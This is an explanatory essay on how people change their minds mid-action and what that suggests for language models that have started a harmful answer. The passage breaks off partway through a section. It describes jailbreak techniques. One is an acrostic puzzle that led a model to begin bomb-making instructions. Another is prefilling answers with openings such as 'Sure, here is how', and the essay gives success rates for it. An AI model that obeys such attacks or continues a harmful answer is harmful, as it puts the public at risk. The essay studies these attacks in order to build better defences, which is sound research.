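# Changing course mid-response: what research on changes of mind suggests for language models that have begun a harmful answer

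## Revising a decision after acting on it, in people and in language models

People sometimes begin to act on a decision and then reverse it. Psychologists call this a change of mind, and they have measured when it happens and how often it corrects an error. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be in a similar position when it has started answering a request it should have declined.

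Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one case. A user gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the phrase "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and told it to put together the first letters of the words and act on the result. The letters spell "bomb". The model wrote the word and began giving instructions for making a bomb. It finished a sentence before writing that it could not provide detailed instructions.

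To stop sooner, the model would have had to detect that the puzzle had become a request for a weapon, and that detection would have had to change the next word despite whatever was pushing the sentence to continue. Detection can happen without the change. Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the danger well before it managed to redirect the answer.

### How a model writes an answer, and learns to refuse

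A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one according to those probabilities, and the new token joins the text. The next step starts from the longer text. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending models against manipulated openings, writes the quantity that the model computes as

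$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

the probability of the token at position *t* given all the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens include the user's request and also the prefix, the part of the answer that already exists. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote the prefix. Ordinary generation also has no delete key, so a model that has written something unfortunate can only take it back by writing more.

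The opening of an answer makes the model likely to continue in the same way because of how it learned. Most of its training consists of predicting the next token in existing text, where a page that opens with "Here are the steps" nearly always goes on to give the steps. So once an answer has opened as a helpful one, helpful continuations take most of the probability. In the bomb case, Anthropic also traced the continuation partly to internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can match to a concept) that promote correct grammar and self-consistency. The pressure from these features eased at the end of the sentence, and the model refused there.

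A refusal is an answer, or the rest of one, in which the model declines to give what the user asked for. Models learn to refuse through further training. In fine-tuning on examples, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with written refusals. In preference tuning, they compare two answers to the same request and make the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. All three methods change the same next-token probabilities that produce everything else the model writes. If the refusals in training nearly always start at the first word, the model gets little practice at refusing partway through an answer, a weakness researchers call shallow safety training.

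### Supplying the opening as a test

To study how a model continues an answer that has started to go wrong, researchers can write the first words themselves, put them where the model's own words would go, and let the model continue. This is usually called prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for customers, recommends it for skipping preambles and forcing answers into a fixed data format. An attacker can use the same method to begin the answer to a harmful request with something like "Sure, here is how". *J-Anchor* notes that the supplied text can also run to several sentences.

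*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures the effect of a supplied opening as the probability that the model complies when given the opening, minus the probability that it complies without it. This difference is informative because a model that would have complied anyway scores near zero.

Plain compliance rates still show roughly how large the problem is. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers supplied five models with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative answer. Averaged over models and lengths, the attack succeeded 49.6% of the time on the original models and 21.7% of the time after a new training method. This is encouraging because the researchers designed the method mainly against attacks in the user's prompt. The benefit was uneven, however, and the attack still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama3-8B, a small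 open model from Meta.

A supplied opening is an imperfect substitute for a model's own mistake, and models can sometimes detect the difference. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected trivial either-or questions, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a given model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked afterwards whether any of the text had come from outside, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their kind, and none of its own unaltered answers.

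Flagging inserted text and resisting it were only loosely related. When Wang and colleagues supplied roughly the first 25 words of a direct answer, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged the text but went along with it in 28% of trials. In another 12%, it returned to its usual preference without flagging anything. This makes it harder to interpret a model's refusal after a supplied harmful opening. The model may be able to abandon a harmful answer of its own, or the inserted words may simply not have matched what it would have written. The study used harmless preferences because these explanations are hard to separate when the text is harmful.

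Access to the test is also narrowing. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1, like Claude Fable 5, returns an error when a customer supplies the opening of a response. This blocks both attackers who use this method and outside researchers.

### Adding up evidence until it reaches a bound

The standard psychological account of a quick decision starts from the fact that evidence is noisy. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models in traffic research, gives the example of someone who must cross a road or wait. Each moment of looking at an approaching car gives an unreliable impression of whether the gap is big enough. The brain adds these impressions into a running total, called the decision variable, which moves one way when an impression favours crossing and the other way when it favours waiting. The person steps out when the total reaches a certain level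 on one side, called a bound, and stays on the kerb when it reaches the bound on the opposite side.

The total moves quickly when the evidence is clear, but can move back and forth when it is unclear. It also does not have to start in the middle. Someone late for a train might start most of the way towards deciding to cross.

The height of the bounds determines how a person trades speed for accuracy. When the bounds are low, a few impressions are enough for a decision, so the person decides quickly, but a short run of misleading impressions can lead to the wrong choice. Raising the bounds makes decisions slower but more often right, because the person takes in more impressions and the rest can outweigh the misleading ones.

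The account so far does not allow for changes of mind, because the process ends at the bound. In *Changes of mind in decision-making* (2009), Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues extended it with an experiment in which people judged the direction of moving dots by reaching left or right, and sometimes switched to the other target mid-reach. They proposed that the brain is still processing some evidence when the hand starts to move. This evidence continues to add to the total, and if it moves the total back as far as a second level, which they call the change-of-mind bound, the hand turns toward the other target.

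### Where the two cases match and where they do not

A model partway through a harmful answer resembles a person partway through a reach in several respects.

| | Person reaching for a target | Model writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Moving dots | The request plus the text so far |
| Action under way | Movement of the hand | Tokens already emitted |
| Evidence not yet used | Signals still in processing when the hand sets off | Information in the model's hidden states that the output does not use |
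| Cost of reversing | Effort of turning the hand | A late refusal, with part of the answer already out |

The main difference is in the first row. Moving the hand does not change the dots, whereas a model's later evidence is partly text that it wrote itself, and a user may have written the rest to mislead it.

Both facts weaken the case for simply adding evidence up. Adding up works for the dots because each new sample gives new information about them, and a person's reach to the left doesn't change how they move. When a model opens an answer with "Sure, here is how", those words give no new information about whether the request is harmful, but they still make the model more likely to comply. Adding up also relies on errors canceling out over time. If a user words every sentence of a request to look innocent, the errors all point in the same direction, and a higher bound then delays the decision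 without improving accuracy much.

Still, text that a model wrote can carry information. In the bomb puzzle, spelling out the word turned a riddle into a recognisable request. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) measured a related effect with a task modelled on evidence-accumulation experiments. They showed seven language models a series of letters, typically forty, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. Keeping a running tally, which gives each letter the same weight, solves the task perfectly. When the models answered directly, they did about as badly as an uninformed guess, and the last few letters influenced their answers far more than the middle ones.

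When the same models wrote out their reasoning first, they did better and weighted the letters almost evenly. In the examples that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back over the letters, wrote down intermediate counts, and used those counts in the final answer. These models apparently had to write down the total that a person keeps without effort. When they answered directly and were told after each game whether they were right, their answers got worse and more confident over ten games.

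This result may not apply to harmful answers, because the evidence consisted of letters rather than signs of harm, and several of the seven models are small. If the same bias does apply, a model answering directly would rely on its own latest sentence and give too little weight to a warning sign several sentences back.

Writing more does not always bring a model closer to the truth. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) tracked whether models had the right answer at each point in their reasoning and found that they could reach it and then abandon it as they kept reasoning. Safety decisions seem to have the opposite problem. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), later thinking rarely departed from the decision that a very short prefix had set. Taken together, these patterns are not much like a steady accumulation of evidence.

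The other rows of the table also need care. A reach makes the first choice visible because the hand sets off for one target. Commitment, the point after which a decision-maker acts on a choice and further evidence has less effect or none, is harder to find in a model. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that commitment "is not a token", because a model's preference for one answer can stabilise while it is still writing the reasoning that supposedly leads to that answer.

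The third row is probably the loosest match. In a person, the unused evidence arrives a fraction of a second late. In a model, it may be present all along in the hidden states, the vectors of numbers the model computes internally at each token, and never reach the output, so more time would not obviously help. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a model complied with harmful requests after a supplied opening, even though it internally represented them as harmful just as strongly as the requests it refused.

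A person who changes direction mid-reach wastes some effort, but their hand still ends on a single target. If a model starts a harmful answer and then refuses, the sentences it has already written stay on the user's screen.

The two columns of the table come from separate literatures, one based on experiments with people and monkeys and the other on training and attacking chatbots. A few studies connect the two. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) looked for changes of mind in artificial agents that are not language models. The agents changed course more often on harder trials, as a monkey did, and their changes corrected errors more often than they caused them.

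Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came closest to drawing the comparison for language models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, which cites the moving-dots experiment as one of its inspirations. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city, passed on advice that supposedly came from another model, and let them answer again. The first answer was visible to the model in half of the conditions and hidden in the other half. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The model never changed its answer when the first one was visible and it received no advice either way.

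In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with a wrong one. The model moved away from the wrong replacement 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its own answer, so it was not merely copying what it saw. The model thus tends to keep an answer it has been shown, but it can abandon that answer if the error is obvious enough. These experiments used complete answers to harmless factual questions, and the model had the chance to reconsider in a new turn of the conversation. They did not test whether a model is as inclined to keep its answer, or as able to abandon it, when it is partway through a harmful one.

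## People who change direction in the middle of a reach

A reach takes about half a second, and the hand can turn on the way, so its path can show that a person has reconsidered, unlike a single button press. Resulaj and colleagues based their moving-dots experiment on this, and later researchers still treat the resulting model as the standard one.

### The experiment

Three people took part in the main experiment. Each held the handle of a robotic arm and watched a patch of dots on a screen. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right while the rest jumped to random positions. The share that moved together varied from 0% to 51.2% and set the difficulty. Participants could watch for up to two seconds, but had to judge the direction as quickly and accurately as they could, then push the handle to a target on that side, 20 centimetres away. Each completed 1,500 test trials after at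 least 500 practice trials.

The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting circle, so a participant who then turned towards the other target had seen nothing new.

The researchers needed a rule for telling a change of mind from an untidy movement. They drew a line from the starting point to the midpoint between the targets and measured the area the hand swept out on the side away from the target it finally reached. They counted a trial as a change of mind if this area exceeded 0.1 square centimetres and the path's widest point lay outside the starting circle. They checked this rule on 400 trials in which all the dots moved together and nobody should have hesitated. Only two trials met it, and both were obvious lapses.

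Most changes corrected an error, though some turned a correct choice into an error, and all three participants were more accurate at the end of the reach than at the start. Stone, Mattingley and Rangelov (2022) report in their review, *On second thoughts*, that changes of mind often correct initial errors in tasks ranging from perceptual judgements to multiple-choice tests.

### Where the correction came from

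Resulaj and colleagues used the delays on either side of a decision to explain how people can correct an error without seeing anything new after they start moving. Signals take time to travel from the eye to the brain areas that weigh them, and a command to move takes time to reach the arm. In earlier recordings from monkeys, these delays were roughly 220 and 80 milliseconds. Their sum is the non-decision time, which the researchers estimated at 300 to 400 milliseconds for their participants. The dots' motion in the last third of a second before the hand moved came too late to affect the first choice, but the brain could still process it afterwards.

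The researchers could test this because the dots moved partly at random. Even when most of the coordinated motion is to the right, stray dots will briefly favour the left. The researchers used a filter to compute motion energy, a measure of how strongly the dots favoured each direction from moment to moment. They then subtracted the average for trials of the same difficulty and direction, which left only the chance fluctuations.

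Across all trials, fluctuations just after the dots appeared tended to favour the side that the hand first moved towards. Fluctuations in the last few hundred milliseconds before movement had little relation to that first choice. But on trials with a change of mind, these late fluctuations tended to favour the other target, where the hand ended up.

This is good evidence against two simpler explanations: that participants reconsidered what they had already seen, or that they knew the right direction but moved their hand the wrong way. Neither would explain why the dots' last movements mattered only on these trials. The timing is only approximate, though, because the filter adds a lag of 50 to 150 milliseconds. Changes of mind were also rare enough that the early fluctuations on those trials were not distinguishable from zero.

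In a companion experiment, participants did not control when they made their first choice. They heard five beeps, half a second apart, and had to start moving on the fourth and arrive on the fifth. The dots appeared at an unpredictable moment before the fourth beep, sometimes only 0.2 seconds before. The dots' early motion again drove the first choice, and their late motion drove the reversals.

### The model in equations

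Let *C* be the strength of the motion, positive for rightward and negative for leftward, and let *k* be a person's sensitivity to it. The decision variable, the running total of evidence, then drifts at an average rate of

$$\mu = kC,$$

with random noise on top. The noise has a variance of one unit per second. The total starts at zero, and the person chooses right if it reaches the bound at +*B* and left if it reaches the bound at −*B*. (The full model also allows for small biases towards one side.) If *μ* is the drift towards the correct side, the probability that the first choice is correct is

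$$P_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\mu B}},$$

and the mean time to reach a bound is

$$t_d = \frac{B}{\mu}\tanh(\mu B).$$

Accuracy depends only on the product of drift and bound, so a higher bound can make up for weak evidence. When the drift is close to zero, the mean decision time is close to *B*², so doubling the bound makes a decision that is nearly a guess take four times as long. The measured reaction time is the decision time plus the non-decision time.

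These equations describe only the first choice. Resulaj and colleagues modeled what follows it by combining the change-of-mind bound with a deadline. If the total has not moved back to that bound by the deadline, the original choice stands.

The distance from the first bound to the change-of-mind bound shows how reluctant a person is to reverse. A person with a distance of *B* would reverse as soon as the evidence was evenly balanced, and one with a distance of 2*B* would wait until the total reached the opposite bound. The three participants' distances were about 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0 times *B*, so all needed evidence that clearly favoured the other side. With the best-fitting deadline, two of them could use all the remaining evidence and the third could use about two thirds.

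### A worked example

If the drift is 0.96 and the bound is 0.7, then 2*μB* is 1.344, and the first choice is correct with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−1.344), or 79.3%. The mean decision time is 0.43 seconds. With a non-decision time of 0.35 seconds, the hand starts moving after 0.78 seconds on average.

At that point 0.35 seconds of evidence remains to be processed. Suppose a reversal requires the total to move a distance of 1.5*B*, which is 1.05 units. Over the remaining time, the drift moves the total about 0.34 units, toward the change-of-mind bound if the first choice was wrong and away from it if the first choice was right. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.59 units over this period, so it can sometimes cover the remaining distance after a wrong choice but seldom after a right one.

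The exact chance has to include paths that touch the bound and then drift away again. For a distance *D*, a remaining time *T* and a drift *ν* in the direction of the change-of-mind bound, it is

$$P_{\text{reverse}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\nu T - D}{\sqrt{T}}\right) + e^{2\nu D}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\nu T - D}{\sqrt{T}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After an error *ν* is +0.96, and the formula gives 18.6%. After a correct choice *ν* is −0.96, and it gives 2.5%. Reversals are therefore more than seven times as likely after an error, although nothing in the model has information about which choices were errors.

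The gain in accuracy is smaller than that ratio suggests, because there are more correct choices to spoil than errors to correct. In 10,000 trials the process would correct 384 errors and spoil 196 correct choices, raising accuracy from 79.3% to 81.2%. The same calculation for other drifts gives these counts per 10,000 trials.

| Drift *μ* | Wrong first choices | Share of these reversed | Errors corrected | Correct choices spoiled |
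|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4,305 | 9% | 401 | 349 |
| 0.5 | 3,318 | 12% | 413 | 291 |
| 0.96 | 2,069 | 19% | 384 | 196 |
| 2 | 573 | 38% | 218 | 54 |

Strong motion makes an error more likely to be reversed but leaves fewer errors to reverse. The number of corrected errors therefore peaks at an intermediate drift, while the number of correct choices changed to wrong ones keeps falling as drift increases. The participants' changes followed the same pattern. Their bounds were about 0.4 in these units, lower than the bound in this example, so the model predicts quicker first choices and more changes for them.

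### Why people leave some of the evidence unused

Someone who cared only about being right would not need a change-of-mind bound. They would wait until all the evidence had come in and then choose the side it favoured. In the example, this strategy would reverse 26.9% of errors and 4.0% of correct choices, for a final accuracy of 81.7%. That is half a percentage point higher than with the bound, but it requires 874 changes per 10,000 trials instead of 580.

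Resulaj and colleagues found that this strategy did not describe their participants. It predicted too many changes, all at the end of the processing period, whereas some participants changed direction early in the reach. Adding the bound and the deadline improved the fit significantly for all three people. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* offers a reason why people changed direction less often than the strategy predicted. Redirecting the hand takes effort, and it takes more the further the reach has gone.

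The researchers fitted the model to half of each person's trials and used it to predict the other half. It explained between 43% and 62% of the variation in how often people corrected errors at each difficulty level. That is reasonable for rare events, but it leaves some room for other mechanisms.

The model also links changes of mind to haste. When two of the participants slowed down on request, their first choices became more accurate and they changed their minds less often, as the model predicts for higher initial bounds. *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* found a similar pattern across 14 participants, in which those who responded faster on average also changed their minds more often.

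However, moving early can help. *Embodied Choice* compared simulated decision-makers that finished deciding before they moved with others that started moving sooner and could change course. The second group balanced speed and accuracy better because they could use evidence that arrived during the movement.

### Does the route to the first choice matter?

In the 2009 model, the total is always exactly at the bound when a person first chooses, however it got there. The model therefore predicts that a choice based on strong early evidence is just as easy to reverse as one that started weakly and gained support later.

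Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022), in *An initial ‘snapshot’ of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, tested this with two flickering grey squares. Participants pressed a key to choose the brighter square and could then change their answer while the squares stayed on screen for another 1.5 seconds. The brightness of each square varied at random every 13 milliseconds, so the researchers could measure the influence of each frame without a filter that blurs the timing. Four people each completed about 5,000 trials. They changed their minds on 24% of trials, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 80%.

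When the first frame strongly favoured the initial choice, people were less likely to reverse that choice, and slower when they did. The original model cannot produce this result.

Turner and colleagues corrected the model by letting the drift vary from trial to trial and tying part of that variation to the first frame. A strong first frame then biases the processing of later evidence for a while. They fitted this version only to the participants' choices and response times, yet it also reproduced the influence of the first frame. When they let the drift vary by the same amount but independently of the first frame, the model predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

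This modestly corrects the 2009 account. Evidence from 200 to 400 milliseconds after the squares appeared predicted changes better than evidence from the first 200 milliseconds. The sample was also small, and two of the five people recruited were study authors. Participants may have paid special attention to the start because the squares appeared at a predictable time.

In the repaired model, the influence of the first frame fades within about 1 to 1.5 seconds, but the prefix of a language model's answer does not fade in this way.

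### Changes after the evidence has run out

If changes of mind come only from evidence that is still being processed, they should stop soon after the evidence ends. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, showed eleven people moving dots for a fixed 800 milliseconds and asked them to respond only after the dots had disappeared. Participants responded by moving a mouse cursor to one of two targets, and in 3% of trials they started towards one and clicked on the other.

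In 82% of the trials where participants changed direction, they had started moving after the dots disappeared, as instructed. In 72% of these, the reversal came more than 450 milliseconds after the dots disappeared, which is later than delayed signals can easily explain. At moderate difficulty, these changes still corrected more errors than they caused.

These changes of mind also tended to follow slow first responses, whereas earlier studies had linked them to fast ones. A person who has hesitated for a long time has had time to process everything, so a different mechanism is probably involved. Atiya and colleagues proposed a circuit in which two groups of neurons, one for each direction, inhibit each other. A third group tracks how uncertain the decision is and excites both equally. This excitation keeps the two groups competing, and the less active one sometimes becomes the more active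 after the movement has started.

Their simulations reproduced the main patterns, including the slow first responses. This shows that such a circuit could cause the changes, but the experiment did not measure any neurons, so the behavioural finding is better supported than the explanation. The behavioural finding is also the closer parallel to a language model that starts a harmful answer, because the model has the whole request before it writes its first token.

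Other researchers have also used competition between options to explain the original kind of change. Albantakis and Deco (2011), in *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making*, simulated a network of 1,000 neurons that tends to settle into one of two stable states, each corresponding to a choice. A change of mind can occur if the hand starts to move before the network has settled, because the other choice can still win.

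After some adjustment by hand, the simulation matched the 2009 results well. It produced occasional double changes, in at most 1.6% of trials, and one of the 2009 researchers confirmed that participants had made these too. Evans, Dutilh and colleagues, in *Double Responding*, likewise found that inhibition between the options helps explain why people sometimes give a second response straight after the first. The reach data therefore support continued processing after the first choice more strongly than they support simple addition of evidence.

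### Reading reversals from brain activity

All of these studies infer the running total from people's behavior. Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014) tried to measure it directly in *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*. They implanted arrays of 96 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of two macaque monkeys. The monkeys watched moving dots for 800 milliseconds, waited for a signal and then looked at one of two targets.

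The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the monkey's choice from the activity of hundreds of recorded units, each a neuron or a small cluster of neurons. (AI researchers use the same technique on a language model's hidden states and call the classifier a probe.) Just before the signal to respond, the classifier was right about 86% of the time, compared with 56% for an average single unit. The researchers also used the classifier's output as a moment-by-moment estimate of the decision variable. On a minority of trials, this estimate switched from one choice to the other while the monkey waited.

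Such a crossing might just be noise in the measurement. To check, Kiani and colleagues used the fact that the monkey could not predict how long each wait would last. On trials with the shortest waits, the classifier still predicted the choice 76% of the time. Its reading partway through a longer wait was therefore a fair guide to what the monkey would have chosen if the signal had come then.

The crossings also matched the 2009 account's predictions. They were more common when the motion was weak, went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, and became rarer as the wait continued. The monkeys had not begun to act, however, so these were changes in a plan. They show that a provisional choice can reverse without any outward sign, but not what happens once a movement is under way.

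In *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields across model-predicted changes*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) report similar evidence from rats doing a task in which the correct answer could change during a trial. They fitted a decision model to the rats' behaviour alone, and the changes of mind it predicted accounted for reversals in the firing of frontal cortex neurons.

Recordings from people are rarer because they depend on electrodes that doctors implant for medical reasons. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025) studied patients awaiting epilepsy surgery. The patients judged moving dots with a computer mouse and rated their confidence. They reversed direction partway in 9.64% of trials.

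Activity in two brain regions looked like the accumulation of evidence. Its link with decision time was strongest before the hand moved in the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, and after the hand moved in the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. Activity in both regions also rose before a change of mind, much as it did before a first decision. Goueytes and colleagues suggest that people change their minds by making a new decision from the evidence that has come in since the first one.

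The result fits the idea that accumulation continues after a choice, but it is tentative. Changes were rare, and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers analyzed only the recording sites with the clearest signs of accumulation. No patient had enough electrodes in both regions for a direct comparison. The dots also stayed on screen during the movement, so the patients were receiving new evidence while still processing what they had already seen.

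### The point at which evidence stops counting

In the 2009 model, reaching a bound starts the movement but does not end the decision. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the moment when a decision does end. Their rats held still while clicks played from the left and right, then turned to the side with more clicks to get water. The clicks played for 0.2 to 1 second, and the researchers recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in 12 rats.

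At first, each click pushed the activity towards one choice or the other. Then the activity turned sharply in a new direction and continued largely on its own, with later clicks having little effect. Luo and colleagues interpreted this switch as the moment of commitment and built a model to estimate when it happened on each trial.

If the researchers were right, clicks after the switch should not have influenced the rat's choice. As predicted, clicks before the estimated moment of the switch affected the choice, and the influence of later clicks dropped abruptly to zero. The moment varied widely between trials and could come a second or more before the rat moved. However, the researchers could locate it in only 34.7% of trials, and the test required it to fall well inside the click period, which left 9,397 of 55,057 trials.

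The beep experiment suggests how this may be consistent with the human results, in which late evidence does reverse choices. Its participants, like the rats, did not decide when to respond. In the version of the model that Resulaj and colleagues used for that experiment, a choice cannot change once the total has reached a bound, so reversals come only from trials in which the beep forced the hand to move before then.

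A person may therefore start moving before committing to a choice, while a rat may commit long before it moves. When people choose when to move, the fitted bounds suggest an intermediate state in which they favour their first choice but strong evidence can still change it. This reconciliation remains a hypothesis because no one has yet made the rat measurement during a human reach.

In the Simons Foundation's *Scientists Pinpoint the Moment of Decision in the Rat Brain*, Carlos Brody, who led the rat study, argues that reversing a committed decision takes more than new evidence, because the brain must first become receptive to input again. This is a prediction, since the experiment did not study reversals, and Brody notes that human brains may work differently.

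In a follow-up study, Brody's group recorded from many more brain regions at once. According to The Transmitter's *Widely distributed brain areas sync to orchestrate decisions in rodents*, the switch appeared across the brain but earliest in the primary motor cortex, which helps control movement. The study used only three rats, and Matteo Carandini, a neuroscientist who was not involved, pointed out that small, unnoticed movements could have affected the recordings.

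### What the model does not cover

Resulaj and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their mechanism. It does not explain how people correct errors caused by confusing which response goes with which stimulus. It would also need additions to cover a person who remembers something relevant or starts to judge the options by different values. In those cases, the person may be using the same evidence differently. The late reversals that Atiya and colleagues observed may be further examples.

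The mechanism also requires an action that can be altered after it starts. An eye movement is ballistic, meaning a person cannot redirect it once it has started. Evidence that arrives during the movement comes too late to change it, though the person may regret the choice or learn from it. The researchers expected people to take longer over the first decision whenever changing it would be hard. A language model likewise cannot redirect a single token, but it can change direction partway through an answer made of many tokens, as a person can during a reach.

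## Language models that settle on refusing or complying at the start

A model can change direction partway through an answer only if training has prepared it to. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mostly prepares a model for the first few tokens of its answer. Much of the later research on when models settle on an answer builds on their experiments.

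The researchers first showed that refusals tend to open the same way. Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test how much these openings matter, the researchers placed similar ones at the start of answers from base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions with no supplied opening, 16.4% after "I cannot" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0% with the longer opening.

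Ordinary text contains many refusals, so a base model can already finish a refusal once it has started. Safety training can therefore succeed by making the model start a refusal and changing nothing else.

### Measuring the depth of safety training

To see whether real models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base model, one token at a time. They gave both models the same harmful request *x* and the same first few tokens of a harmful answer, and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the next token *v*. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

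$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where *k* is the position in the answer and *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub> is the harmful text before it. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. It grows as training moves probability onto tokens that the base model made unlikely.

Suppose the base model starts its answer with "Sure" 60% of the time and "I" 40% of the time, and training changes these probabilities to 1% and 99%. The divergence at the first token is then 0.86. If both models give the same probabilities ten tokens into a harmful answer, the divergence there is zero, and the trained model is no safer than the base model from that point on.

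In both model families, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. The models' behaviour fit this pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered harmful requests on its own, but when the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. Supplying 40 tokens raised this only to 57.0%, so most of the increase came from the first 5.

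The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring the result close to zero by making the first token very unlikely, even if the rest remains almost certain to follow once that token is written. Ordinary safety tests would not reveal that the model still tends to complete harmful answers it has begun, because it hardly ever writes the first token.

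### Why training takes the shortcut

Qi and colleagues traced the shortcut to the responses models are trained on. When developers train on written examples, the people writing refusals don't naturally write half a set of harmful instructions and then decline to continue. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it produces too few harmful openings for the scoring system to penalise what follows them.

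A written refusal can run to hundreds of tokens, and training covers all of them, but the later ones have little effect. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that this is because the base model already predicts them well. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. The first token of a refusal might start at 0.02 and get a push of 0.98, while a later token that starts at 0.95 gets a push of only 0.05.

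Lyu and colleagues proved that if a base model predicts each next token with near certainty after some point, the training signal beyond that point becomes small. The proof covers training on examples and a common form of preference tuning. When they measured two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, for both refusals and harmful answers, but only to around 0.5. That is high for open-ended text but far from certainty. The mechanism probably makes training affect the start of an answer more, but at these probabilities it seems too weak to confine training there. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly attributes the problem to training signals that concentrate on early tokens and decay later.

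### Training on answers that begin badly

The remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed was to write the examples that nobody writes naturally. Each one contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal, so that the first step of a bomb recipe runs straight into "I cannot fulfill your request". They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further by minimising

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

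The first term of the training objective rewards the model for giving the refusal *r* after the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*. Half of the time *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term preserves the model's original answers *y′* to harmless requests *x′*.

Retraining with only 256 harmful examples cut the success rate of a 5-token harmful opening from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of a 40-token opening from 57.0% to 4.5%. The retrained model also diverged more from the base model at later tokens, as the researchers intended. Its general usefulness fell slightly. In a standard comparison with an older model, it won 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining.

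The training also helped against attacks that do not supply an opening. One such attack adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and its success rate on the 330 instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. However, the supplied openings in these tests were well within the 100 tokens that training covered, and this kind of protection weakens further into a response.

A separate experiment tested the importance of the first tokens from the opposite direction, by protecting them during harmful training. Ordinary training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. With an added penalty that mainly stopped the first five tokens from changing, the rate reached only 4.6%. This is strong evidence that the model's safety depended on those tokens, but the method preserves a shallow defence and doesn't deepen it.

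*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the decision concentrated in one place but moves it. The model first writes an assessment of the request, then a token that states its decision, then a response. The trained model diverges from the untrained one across the assessment, most strongly near the decision token. An attacker can no longer succeed simply by replacing the first words of a refusal. But the two models converge after the decision token, so a wrong decision would probably be as hard to reverse as before.

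### What the first token of reasoning reveals

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which should give them a chance to reconsider. The opening of that thinking reveals little about whether the model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) traced how a reasoning model chose its opening word, layer by layer. The last layers promoted words such as "Okay" and suppressed words such as "Sorry", whether the model eventually refused or gave a harmful answer.

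In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora examined the hidden state that produces a model's first word. They studied four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The models responded to 2,500 harmful requests and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which resembled harmful requests. The researchers used a vote among four safety classifiers to decide whether each final answer was a refusal.

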